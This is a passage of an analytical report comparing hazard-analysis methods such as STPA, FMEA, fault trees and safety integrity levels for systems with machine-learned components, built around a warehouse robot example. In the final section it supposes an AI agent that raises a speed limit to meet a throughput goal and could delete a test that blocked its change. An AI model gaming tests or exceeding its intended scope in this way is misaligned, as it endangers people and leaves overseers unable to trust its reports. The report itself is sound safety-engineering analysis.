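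People at Boeing knew that repeated activation was possible but dismissed it because they assumed pilots would cancel each input. They must have dismissed many other scenarios for similar reasons, and been right about most of them. Nobody has counted those scenarios, so the accident reports can't show how many false alarms a more cautious team would have had to investigate. The reports also can't show how common interaction hazards are, because people who write about such hazards choose accidents that illustrate them.

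In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook the reasons for the original design. If Waymo's cars had driven through dark junctions without waiting for confirmation and one had killed a cyclist, the obvious missing constraint would have been that a car must wait for confirmation. The lessons from the two robotaxi cases also conflict. The Cruise accident suggests that a car should stay still when it has lost track of a person, while San Francisco's complaint about Waymo is that stationary cars obstruct ambulances. Neither moving nor stopping is always safe, and a rule written in response to one accident can easily make the other more likely.

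Rules written after an accident also tend to be too narrow. Waymo's remedies dealt mainly with power cuts. It added an alert for spikes in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there would ask for help less often. On 4 July 2026, its cars were again involved in gridlock during the city's celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

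The broader constraint, that the fleet must not block streets when many cars run into trouble at once, covers power cuts, crowds and floods. Writing it before December 2025 might have taken unusual foresight, but by the November storm it only required generalizing from what had happened eleven months earlier.

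## Does control-theoretic analysis find hazards that other methods miss?

Comparing what two analysts find when they apply different methods to the same design is a fairer test than looking back at an accident. Engineers have run several such comparisons between STPA and older methods. In most of them, they reported that STPA revealed hazards the older methods had missed, including some in which no component fails. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because STPA's developers ran many of the comparisons and nobody has a complete list of the real hazards to check the results against. Analysts using older methods also find some hazards that analysts using STPA miss.

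### Failure modes and fault trees

Two older methods appear in most of the comparisons. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst divides a system into parts and asks how each part could fail, why, and what would happen to the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system. One failure it lists is a software defect that stops the brakes from switching from automatic to manual control. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. This failure got 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125.

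An FMEA of the warehouse robot would have a row for the worn brake and might have one for a planner that commands more than 2.0 m/s. It would probably have no row for a planner that commands exactly 2.0 m/s at the blind corner, because that isn't a failure.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, starting with one unwanted event and tracing its possible causes downward. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. An analyst who knows the probabilities of the causes at the bottom can calculate the probability of the event at the top. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015).

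Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's detector misses one person in 1,000 and its brake fails one time in 10,000. In a simple fault tree, the robot hits someone if a person steps out and either the detector misses them or the brake fails. The chance of a collision each time someone steps out is then about 0.001 + 0.0001, or 1.1 in 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the tree has no branch for a collision that happens because the robot takes the blind corner too fast while every component works.

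An analyst could add that branch. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, as STPA does, and its causes don't all have to be failures. Although FMEA is named for failure modes, its software version also covers components that behave incorrectly without breaking. The methods differ mainly in what they prompt an analyst to think about, so experiments are needed to find out how much this matters.

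### Comparisons by STPA's developers

In 2014, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended practice for assessing aircraft safety that includes functional hazard assessment, fault trees and FMEA. They used STPA to analyse an aircraft wheel brake system that ARP 4761 includes as a worked example. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, the team identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) use the same example to argue that the ARP 4761 process is too limited for modern aircraft.

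The people who did the new analysis had also developed the method. The engineer Matthew Squair pointed out on a mailing list for safety specialists that they were comparing their work with a worked example in a guidance document. Ladkin replied in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), defending the redoing of a worked example as a standard way to compare methods but warily avoiding generalising from it. Ladkin still agreed that engineers need to do better than the traditional methods.

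Sulaman and colleagues describe two other comparisons, which used analyses from real projects. For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, the STPA analysts found every cause of loss listed in the fault trees used to certify it, as well as others involving software and system design. For a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean where normal separation rules would prevent it, the STPA analysts identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses. These comparisons are better evidence than the brake example because the official analyses had to satisfy real authorities. But the STPA analysts worked after those analyses were complete, so they could have known what was in them.

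A study by Johnson (2017) bears most directly on interactions. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists it among 60 uses of STPA in aviation. One team of experts used STPA to analyse an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic, and another team used functional hazard assessment. Johnson sorted the ways several controllers can coordinate badly into nine categories. The functional hazard assessment found none of the scenarios in five categories, which held about 45% of the known scenarios, and missed 55% of the scenarios in the other four, so it found about a quarter overall.

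That is a large gap in the kind of hazard STPA was meant to find. But the list of scenarios came largely from the STPA team, so the comparison could show only what the other team had missed.

Other publications predict that older methods would do worse but do not test this. Wataru Suzuki's 2025 thesis, in MIT's list of STPA publications, examines a plan to automate part of the driving on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen railway. In one scenario, the system does not detect a passenger caught between the train and the platform doors as the train is about to leave, although no component has failed. The thesis suggests that failure-based methods might overlook such cases. This is plausible, but a good railway engineer might well find this scenario too, using a fault tree for "train drags passenger".

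### Comparisons by other researchers

Sulaman and colleagues ran their study partly because STPA's developers had been involved in the earlier comparisons. They studied a collision avoidance system that uses radar and a camera to look for obstacles, warns the driver of a likely crash, and brakes by itself if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher analysed it with STPA, and another, who had not seen those results, used FMEA. The two analyses took about the same time.

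The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst 21. After the researchers had matched the two lists, 30 distinct hazards remained. The paper gives the types as percentages, which correspond to these numbers (a hazard can be of more than one type):

| | Found only with STPA | Found with both | Found only with FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Interaction between components | 2 | 3 | 0 |
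| Software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |

STPA found five interaction hazards and the other method found three, as STPA's developers would expect. But this is a difference of only two hazards in a comparison between two people, and the researchers concluded that the methods complement each other.

These counts depend on how finely an analyst divides the hazards, since splitting one hazard into three makes the list longer without finding anything new. Two of the STPA entries were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. The paper's text therefore gives 13 shared hazards, counting the FMEA entries, and leaves nine for STPA alone.

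The STPA analysis also looks rather like an FMEA. Its hazards include "system dysfunction due to missing apply brakes signal", and most of the causes are broken parts and lost or late messages. It treats sensor readings as commands. In Leveson and Thomas's method, a hazard would be a state of the whole car, such as being too close to the vehicle ahead. A supporter of STPA could fairly call this a weak test of the method. But the analyst had five years of research experience in safety and followed published guidance, so other newcomers to STPA would probably work similarly.

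Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a larger experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, divided into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, or a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software. The students didn't know that the researchers expected STPA to do best.

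| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The students found more with STPA than with either of the other methods, and the differences in the first column were statistically significant. They also took longer with STPA. Compared with FMEA, they reported about 36% more requirements in 23% more time, so they reported requirements only about 10% faster. They used nearly all of the two hours allowed for STPA and might have found more with more time.

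The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", gives the share of everything the three groups reported for a system. Recall normally means the share of the true items that were found. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that a requirement was counted again each time another group reported it. If all three groups had written identical lists, each method would have scored 33%, whether the lists were excellent or poor. So the experiment shows that the students wrote more requirements with STPA, but not how many important ones they missed. Each average also comes from only three group reports.

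Ranking methods by number of findings also rewards trivial findings. For example, an analyst of the warehouse robot could list fifty ways to lose a camera signal and still miss the corner. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* instead compares STPA with functional hazard analysis on their procedures and the quality of the resulting requirements. It rates STPA higher, but judging procedures can't show which real hazards an analyst would have missed.

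### Tests against real events

Researchers can get around the missing list by choosing a system that has already had an accident and hiding the accident from the analysts. Thomas reported such a test in 2020. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, teams of experienced practitioners each used a different method to analyse a cooling system and its automation. Flaws in the real design, including automation that was unsafe in some situations and wrong assumptions about the operators, had led to catastrophic events. Only the STPA analysis identified these flaws.

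This is a much better design than counting entries, because the answer came from outside the analysis. But it tested only one system, whose flaws were of the kind STPA looks for. A fair series of tests would include accidents with other causes, such as corroded pipes and worn brakes. It would also report how many other warnings each team gave, since a team that warns about everything will always include the accident that happened.

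In the report's most impressive case, an engineer in 2014 applied STPA to an aircraft engine control system that had already passed the standard safety assessment and two years of flight testing. The analysis found that a single cause could produce a catastrophic failure, and it identified 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. These findings led to several late design changes.

The FAA had approved control systems with the same purpose on other aircraft without an STPA analysis. On two occasions, such a system unexpectedly shut down both engines. Thomas and Van Houdt write that both events happened exactly as the earlier analysis had predicted, and that the changes made after the second event matched its recommendations. The analysis was written years before the events, so hindsight could only have influenced the judgement that they matched. A list of more than 30 causes also makes a match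 more likely. Even so, this is about as strong as evidence for STPA from a single case can be.

The rest of the FAA report relies more on opinion. About 20 FAA specialists and experts from NASA and from European, Brazilian and UN aviation bodies learned STPA and tried it on real systems. They found flaws that professional teams had overlooked, and everyone who answered said STPA added something to current practice. Most also thought it would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably, but they already knew what those problems were. John Thomas, one of the report's two authors, also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

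The published cases are probably not typical, either. Many of the 60 aviation examples come from talks at the annual STPA workshop, where people are less likely to present disappointing projects. Some successes may also go unpublished. The experts noted that a company has little reason to tell regulators about new dangers in its own product if the required methods did not reveal them.

### Different analysts, different results

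Critics often say that STPA's results depend too much on who does the analysis. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, acknowledged that people had been applying the method ad hoc and proposed a formal structure for it. The handbook and the 2025 SAE standard have since made the procedure more uniform.

Supporters also reply that all hazard analysis has this problem. Sulaman and colleagues agree that two analysts who start with the same information are unlikely to get the same results, whatever the method. Some evidence suggests that STPA can produce consistent results. Thomas and Van Houdt report that other groups of trained practitioners later analysed the system from the engine control study and consistently found its known flaws.

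According to the same report, an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator, usually someone with years of practice on large projects, and has limited success without one. This may well be true, and it fits the poor results of the untrained team that Thomas and Young audited. But this requirement also makes the method hard to test, because its supporters can blame any bad result on the analyst. To test it properly, researchers would need to define in advance what makes an analyst qualified, give several qualified analysts the same system, and publish everything they missed.

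### No probabilities

STPA leaves out likelihood, so a company with 300 scenarios and money to fix 40 needs another way to choose among them. An FMEA, by contrast, gives its users a ranked list. Supporters of STPA can reply with Leveson and Thomas's objection to failure rates for software, arguing that a ranking based on guesses looks more precise than it is.

The scores in the collision avoidance study support part of this reply. The FMEA analyst gave sensor impersonation by an attacker the highest severity, 5, but the lowest likelihood, 1, for an overall score of 15. A fault in the warning display ranked higher, at 18, although its severity was only 3. Sulaman and colleagues admit that such scores can mislead. The likelihood of an attack is a guess, and changing it from 1 to 2 would double the overall score.

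But a company still has to decide what to fix first, and without an estimate of likelihood, that decision depends on who happens to make it. The sensible approach is probably to find the scenarios with STPA and then rank them with another scheme. The helicopter maker Bell has used STPA alongside ARP 4761 and MIL-STD-882E in this way, according to Thomas and Van Houdt. Bell's engineers had intended to add the new findings to their existing analyses, but the format of a functional hazard assessment could not represent some of them.

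### The amount of work

The evidence on effort is mixed. The Stuttgart students needed more time for STPA, the two collision avoidance analysts needed about the same amount of time, and the defence company L3Harris reported identifying relevant hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques. *Hazard analysis of collision avoidance system using STPA*, which first presented the STPA half of the car study, describes the effort as moderate.

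These results could all be correct, because the amount of work depends on the system. An FMEA has to cover every part, including parts whose failure would harm nobody, so the work grows with the number of parts. An STPA analyst starts from a few hazards and can stop investigating a cause once there is an effective way to prevent it. But the number of commands and situations to check grows quickly when many controllers interact. For a simple pump with 30 parts and one switch, FMEA is probably quicker.

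STPA might also save work elsewhere. The FAA report suggests that an aircraft system built mostly to the middle assurance level, C, with level A monitors and a thorough STPA, could be safer than one in which every flight-critical component meets level A. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a test would be valuable because level A software is expensive.

### Completeness

Before Boeing tried an automated system for test flights, its chief pilot asked how the engineers could prove that they had thought of every way it could go wrong. The engineers used STPA, partly to answer this question, and found many new hazard scenarios in a system that had already flown in similar tests. The analysis was useful, but it couldn't prove that no hazards remained.

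The two lists from the collision avoidance study allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed, using a technique ecologists use to count animals. The FMEA analyst found half of the hazards on the STPA list, 11 of 22. If that analyst also found half of all the hazards that exist, the 19 found with FMEA imply a total of 38. The two lists together contain 30, so eight would be on neither. The true number is probably higher, because obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

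At least one missing hazard can occur without any component failing. The system resets if the driver responds to the warning in time, and a driver who intervenes during automatic braking switches the system off for that collision. A driver who brakes too gently could therefore lose the automatic braking that would have prevented the crash. The STPA worksheet included a question about whether the driver's reset signal could be unsafe, but the analyst marked the danger as negligible because automatic braking would prevent a collision, even though the reset might disable that braking.

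## How does each approach handle a component that was trained and not specified?

Integrity levels and interaction hazards both depend on each component having a specification. But nobody has a complete specification for a learned component such as the warehouse robot's person detector. Its developers started with thousands of images in which someone had marked the people, and a training program adjusted a neural network until its answers mostly matched the marks. The developers therefore have data and a measured error rate, but no set of rules for a reviewer to check.

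### When has a detector failed?

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, depends on tracing each piece of software back to a requirement, and each requirement back to a hazard. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, explain that this fails for trained software because a team can write the top requirement, "identify pedestrians", but not the rules for recognising one. Training images can't replace those rules, because they inevitably leave out some of what the detector will meet. Perception may even be "inherently unspecifiable", since rules capture only part of a human category such as "pedestrian" and examples have to supply the rest. A team can still write partial rules. For example, if no pedestrian is over 9 feet (2.7 m) tall, the software can reject any detection taller than that, though this doesn't help it find a pedestrian it has missed.

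Suppose the robot's detector misses a kneeling worker and the robot hits the worker. One engineer could call this a failure, because the detector is supposed to detect people. Another could answer that the company accepted a detector that misses one person in 1,000, and that this was one of those misses. Neither would find anything to repair, because the network calculated the output that followed from its training.

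Their disagreement makes it unclear whether the collision is a component failure or an interaction hazard. If every missed person counts as a failure, the detector fails regularly, and the collision is a component failure. If the specification is an error rate, the detector met it, and the collision is an interaction hazard, because the rest of the robot relied too heavily on a detector with a known weakness. The second description is usually more useful to a designer, because the team knew about the misses in advance and could have planned for them.

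Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, counts every wrong answer from a network as a failure, which gives engineers a probability of failure they can work with. A network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so it doesn't fail at random as a worn part does. The randomness comes from what the camera happens to see, so the network's probability of failure is the combined frequency of all the inputs it gets wrong.

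The error rate therefore depends on the workplace as well as the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector misses 1 in 1,000 people in ordinary clothes and 1 in 20 people in yellow vests, which were rare in its training images. If 2% of the people in its view wear vests, it misses about 2 in 1,000 overall. If the warehouse then gives vests to half of its staff to make them easier to see, the detector misses more than 25 in 1,000, even though the network hasn't changed.

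An average error rate can also hide poor performance on a group the detector rarely encounters. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes experiments in which a pedestrian detector was unreliable for children. In fog, it consistently missed them but only occasionally detected adults late. Each type of pedestrian had only five fog runs, but a weakness this consistent doesn't need many runs to show up. On a road where few children walk, it would barely affect the overall error rate.

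A single wrong answer is often harmless. In a test case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), tracking software loses a stopped car ahead only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. It takes five more misses to cause a crash.

Pai uses the same kind of margin to work back from a safety target to how well the network must perform. The example is a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows missed signs on 4 in 10,000 flights. Because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, Pai halves this to 2 misses per 10,000 signs. The network examines 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of them. If three detections were enough (an invented threshold) and each miss were independent of the others, the network could miss the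 sign in nearly 30% of images and still meet the target.

Misses are rarely independent, though. Twelve images of the same dirty sign in the same fog are nearly identical, so a network that misses the sign in the first will probably miss it in the rest. In the extreme case, where the network detects each sign in all 12 images or in none, the same network would miss 30% of the signs.

### What testing can confirm

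Many safety targets are far stricter than 2 in 10,000, and testing alone cannot confirm them. Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*^(−*λT*). After a test with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *λ* at which so good a result would have had only a 5% chance:

*e*^(−*λT*) = 0.05, which gives *λ* ≈ 3/*T*

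So 1,000 hours without a failure support a claim of no more than 3 failures per 1,000 hours. A claim of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, needs 30 million failure-free hours. The table shows how long that would take for one robot running non-stop, and for the fleet of 100 robots from the earlier example, each running 6,000 hours a year.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Level reached | Failure-free hours needed | One robot | 100 robots |
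|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years | 5 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 50 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 500 years |

A company with a million robots could collect 30 million hours in two days. But it would collect them in working warehouses, with people in the robots' way, so the test would begin after the decision it was meant to inform. Every robot would also have to run the same software, and someone would have to notice each failure. The robots would have to run in conditions like those of later use, because an hour in an empty aisle doesn't test a person detector.

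Testing can show that a component meets a modest target. The same rule applies to encounters as well as hours, so detecting 3,000 people without a miss supports a claim of no more than 1 miss in 1,000. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that the tests must be a random sample of real working conditions and that the testers need a correct way to judge each answer. Where data are scarcer, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) advises also quantifying the uncertainty of the estimated failure rate.

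The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, yet engineers approve it for aircraft, where the target for catastrophic failures is about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers can do this because they also examine the design and how the software was built, which makes them confident that it contains few faults or none. If they are 95% confident that it has none, then *n* hours of testing without a failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more hours without one. So 10,000 hours of testing could justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and a clean record in service would justify the next stage. In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, engineers can't use this method for neural networks, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough to have that confidence before testing.

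*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) concludes that engineers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining, because they can't tell in detail what the change has affected. Safety standards also allow a company to rely on a long record of safe use, but only if the software has stayed exactly the same. A company that retrains a detector approved on this basis, even to correct its errors, can no longer rely on the earlier record.

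Suppose the fleet of 100 robots has spent four years gathering evidence for the SIL 2 rate when the detector misses the kneeling worker. One failure raises the total needed from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. If the team leaves the detector alone, it needs almost four more years without a failure. If it retrains the detector to recognise kneeling people, the count restarts and it needs five. Almost any team would retrain, and rightly. Some of the old evidence probably still applies, since the new detector will resemble the old one in most situations, but the team has to judge how much of it to keep.

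### How the car standards have changed

Salay and colleagues also checked which of ISO 26262's software techniques apply to a trained model. Of the 34 techniques for individual software units, about 40% did not apply, such as a ban on using one variable name for several purposes. Others did, such as deliberately introducing faults, which engineers can do by breaking some of a neural network's links. They recommended describing techniques by their purpose, setting requirements for the coverage of training data, and adding backup recognisers trained on different data. They advised against using one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, because that leaves no stable components to analyse separately.

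Another of its recommendations was to extend the definition of a hazard beyond malfunctions. The industry has since done something similar in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a separate standard for dangers that arise without a fault. The causes it lists include an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly, which ISO describes as particularly relevant to machine learning. Engineers following the standard can record a missed pedestrian as a "functional insufficiency" and look for the conditions that trigger it, without having to settle whether it is a failure. The standard also covers some interactions between functions, such as a parking brake that comes on while the car is driving itself.

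A component may need this analysis even if it has no integrity level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026) describes a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned component helps judge whether a road is suitable. If it wrongly approves one, the driver may let go where the car needs a human to steer.

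Under ISO 26262, the team rated this event QM, the label for ordinary development practice, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Its severity was S2 and its controllability C2, and in the standard's scoring scheme those scores lead to QM only if the situation is rare. Under ISO 21448, a hazard that could injure someone and isn't generally controllable needs further assessment at this stage, even if the situation is rare. The case shows that applying two standards to the same car can lead to different decisions about whether to assess a hazard further. It doesn't show how often QM components are dangerous, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume, for the sake of the example, that the remaining risk was too high.

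In December 2024, ISO extended both standards to AI with the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It states that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. A company must instead make a project-specific case that the AI in its vehicle is safe enough. The specification has sections on training data, monitoring after sale, and approval of retrained models. An annex gives an example of STPA.

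This approach suits a trained component better than a fixed list of techniques does, but it gives an outside assessor less to check against. It also starts late, because hazard analysis is outside the specification's scope. The guidance is for AI to which someone could foreseeably assign safety requirements, so a team that sees no safety role for its route planner could decide not to use it. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

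### Relying less on the learned part

If nobody can confirm that a detector is reliable enough, designers can make the system depend on it less. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding learned components with "guards", simpler systems that check behaviour during operation and step in when necessary. For example, if an AI-controlled drone is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position and override the AI at the boundary. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the guard then takes over the integrity level, and engineers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety.

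The warehouse robot's guard could be a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object without recognising what it is, together with the clear-view speed limiter described earlier. Suppose that people step out in front of the fleet 1,000 times a day, the detector misses one person a day, and the guard fails once in 10,000 times it is needed. A person would then be unprotected about once every 27 years. The detector could not achieve that alone, but with a guard it only has to be good enough to keep emergency stops rare.

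This calculation ignores common cause failures, such as airborne dust blinding both the detector and the scanner. Bloomfield and Rushby call such multiplication simplistic and see no feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently.

Guards work less well when their checks depend on understanding the scene. A conventional program can check whether a self-driving car's next manoeuvre would hit anything, but it may have to rely on a learned component to detect what is on the road. If that component misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits them. The component can also detect a person but misclassify them. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and other labels, and never correctly predicted her path.

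An emergency brake that reacts to any object ahead would avoid this problem, but it would often brake unnecessarily and would not prevent every kind of collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several layers, as in nuclear power stations. A second learned system, with different sensors or software, would deal with most problems gently, and a conventional emergency system would act as the last resort. Designers can also make the task easier, for example by running an automated shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it doesn't need sophisticated perception.

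### Adapting STPA

A missing specification causes less trouble in STPA, because a stop command that never comes is unsafe whether or not anyone calls it a failure. The fourth step, finding causes, is difficult because nobody can find a faulty rule by reading through a neural network. The analyst has to examine the network's data, training and operating conditions instead.

An engineer at Amazon Robotics did this for a warehouse robot with a top speed of 2.0 m/s. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a set of slides for a workshop at MIT in March, includes these scenarios:

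| Change in the warehouse | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|
| Staff wear yellow vests that don't match the training data | It may not stop for them, although no component has failed |
| The colour of the lighting shifts | Accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, and nothing raises an alarm |
| 50 robots work where designers planned for 20 | The processing delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds |
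| 15 people and 8 other robots are nearby | The total delay reaches 116 milliseconds, with each component within its specification |

The last two are interaction hazards of the kind STPA is meant to find. When the delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds, a robot moving at 2.0 m/s travels another 32 cm before it reacts. The total in the final row exceeds Negri's normal limit of 100 milliseconds for ordering a stop, and no test of a single component would reveal this.

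Analysts can also extend the control structure to the people who prepare the data. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to the training data of an image generator. In some of its scenarios, the team responsible for safety requirements has too many reviews to do, so the product team goes ahead with outdated filters, which let harmful images into the data. For the robot, an analyst could ask how the people who collect training images would hear about a new uniform.

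If one network controls an entire machine, the analyst has no internal structure to draw. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a delivery drone whose network learned to fly by trial and error. The method divides the flight into phases, such as obstacle avoidance and landing. It then tests each phase with disturbances such as wind of up to 40 mph, noisy sensors and delayed responses, and uses the dangerous results to plan the next round of training.

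This version of STPA is meant to estimate how likely each scenario is, which the standard method does not do. But it can do so only for disturbances that somebody has included. The team also has to repeat the tests after each round of training, because each round produces a new network. Senczyszyn and colleagues say the method cannot provide formal guarantees.

### From hazards to safeguards

Many software products have so few safeguards that an analyst has little to draw in STPA's second step. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) use that step to design new safeguards. They treat the trained model as an unreliable component and ask what else in the system could prevent each hazard or reduce the harm. For an app that uses a language model to recommend walking trails, they listed 145 losses for 20 groups of people, then 1,159 hazards, which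 they merged into 50. They did this with help from the language model GPT-4o, and generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

The analysis did improve the design. Hong and colleagues had planned a dashboard for monitoring the app, but through the third and fourth steps they noticed that nothing ensured anyone would look at it. They then added automatic alerts and a person to check on the operator every month.

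But the quick analysis produced fifty hazards, far more than Leveson and Thomas advise, and one of them, that the app lacks a central dashboard, is really a missing solution. The list includes recommending trails in dangerous conditions, but Hong and colleagues chose three other hazards to design safeguards for: poor personalisation, missing monitoring and the inability to withdraw consent. They admit that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable, and their position paper doesn't test whether the safeguards work.

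Negri uses STPA in a similar way to design a "runtime safety supervisor" for the warehouse robot. This would be an extra controller between the human operator and the navigation software. It would watch for unfamiliar images, falling accuracy and growing delays, and predict what might happen next. The original robot can only carry on or make an emergency stop, whereas the supervisor could also slow it down. In unfamiliar conditions, it would have to slow the robot to 0.5 m/s within two seconds.

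That should help with gradual changes such as new lighting. It would help less at a blind corner, because a robot that slows steadily from 2.0 to 0.5 m/s over two seconds covers 2.5 m, and the person is only 2.0 m away. The supervisor also has to recognise that an image is unfamiliar, which is another perception task with its own errors. The design still relies on training to detect hazards, and its target of 98% detection across 50,000 test scenarios would allow 1,000 misses.

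The supervisor is a proposal still in development. As of March 2026, Amazon had not scheduled the planned 30-day pilot with 10 robots or the six-month trial with 120. Even if all the robots ran continuously without a dangerous failure, they would accumulate only about 530,000 hours. By the 3/*T* rule, that would support a dangerous failure rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the range for SIL 1.

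### Limits and error rates

STPA lets engineers put limits on a learned component without understanding how it works. The rule that the robot must be able to stop within its clear view applies to any detector the company installs, and it still applies after retraining. But the analysis doesn't show how often the detector will miss someone, so the company can't tell from the analysis whether a guard will have to act once a year or once an hour, or whether the risk is acceptable where no guard is possible.

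A company using an integrity level has to state the failure rate it needs before it starts testing. This is useful even if the target is out of reach. If a team works out that its fleet would need 50 years to confirm that a detector meets SIL 3, it has a good reason to design a guard instead. But customers may mistake the level for a measured result, when for a learned component it may be closer to an unconfirmed target.

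For the warehouse robot, it is probably best to use STPA to find the limits, assign a strict safety level to the guard that enforces them, and set a target for the detector that tests can confirm. If that target is 1 miss in 1,000 people, the team can repeat the test with 3,000 new encounters each time it retrains the network. This arrangement works because a laser scanner can measure distance without recognising a person. A car that must tell someone lying in the road from a plastic bag still depends on its learned perception, and neither approach can yet show that such a component is reliable enough to trust alone.

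## How does each approach handle an AI agent with open-ended behaviour?

An AI agent is a program built around a general-purpose AI model that carries out tasks by using tools. It might run code, edit files or fill in web forms. Its behaviour is open-ended because nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Unlike an agent, the warehouse robot's person detector has only one job, and its designers know what its output controls, though it has no complete specification either.

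Suppose the robot's manufacturer uses an agent to maintain the route planner's software, and an engineer asks it to increase deliveries per hour. The agent raises the planner's top speed from 1.5 to 2.0 m/s, runs the planner's tests, which all pass, and reports that it has finished. This creates the same hazard at the blind corner as in the earlier example, where a human team made the same change. But the agent could also have shortened the robots' charging breaks, redrawn the map of the shelves or deleted a test that blocked its change.

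### Why one label doesn't fit

To classify a function, an analyst has to name it and then consider what it protects people from or what its malfunction could cause. "Maintaining software" is too broad to classify this way. TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, defines usage levels for AI, and one agent could fall under several of them in an afternoon. It might diagnose brake wear (A2), draft code for the brake controller (B1 or B2) and forecast next week's orders (D).

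The analyst could classify each task separately, but an agent may do hundreds a day, and a task that sounds harmless, such as tidying old settings, could change a speed limit. Assigning the strictest level to every task would in effect ban the agent, because testing can't confirm that even a detector meets that level.

The agent's effects also depend on its permissions and on the people who check its work:

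| What the manufacturer lets the agent do | What happens when it chooses 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|
| Read the code and answer questions | An engineer reads a suggestion and can ignore it |
| Propose changes for approval | The change waits for an engineer, who may or may not think of the corner |
| Release updates to the robots | The whole fleet takes the corner at 2.0 m/s the next morning |

The model is the same in every row. An administrator can move the agent from the top row to the bottom one by changing a setting, which doesn't create a new version of the model that would prompt someone to classify it again.

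### The EU rule for general-purpose systems

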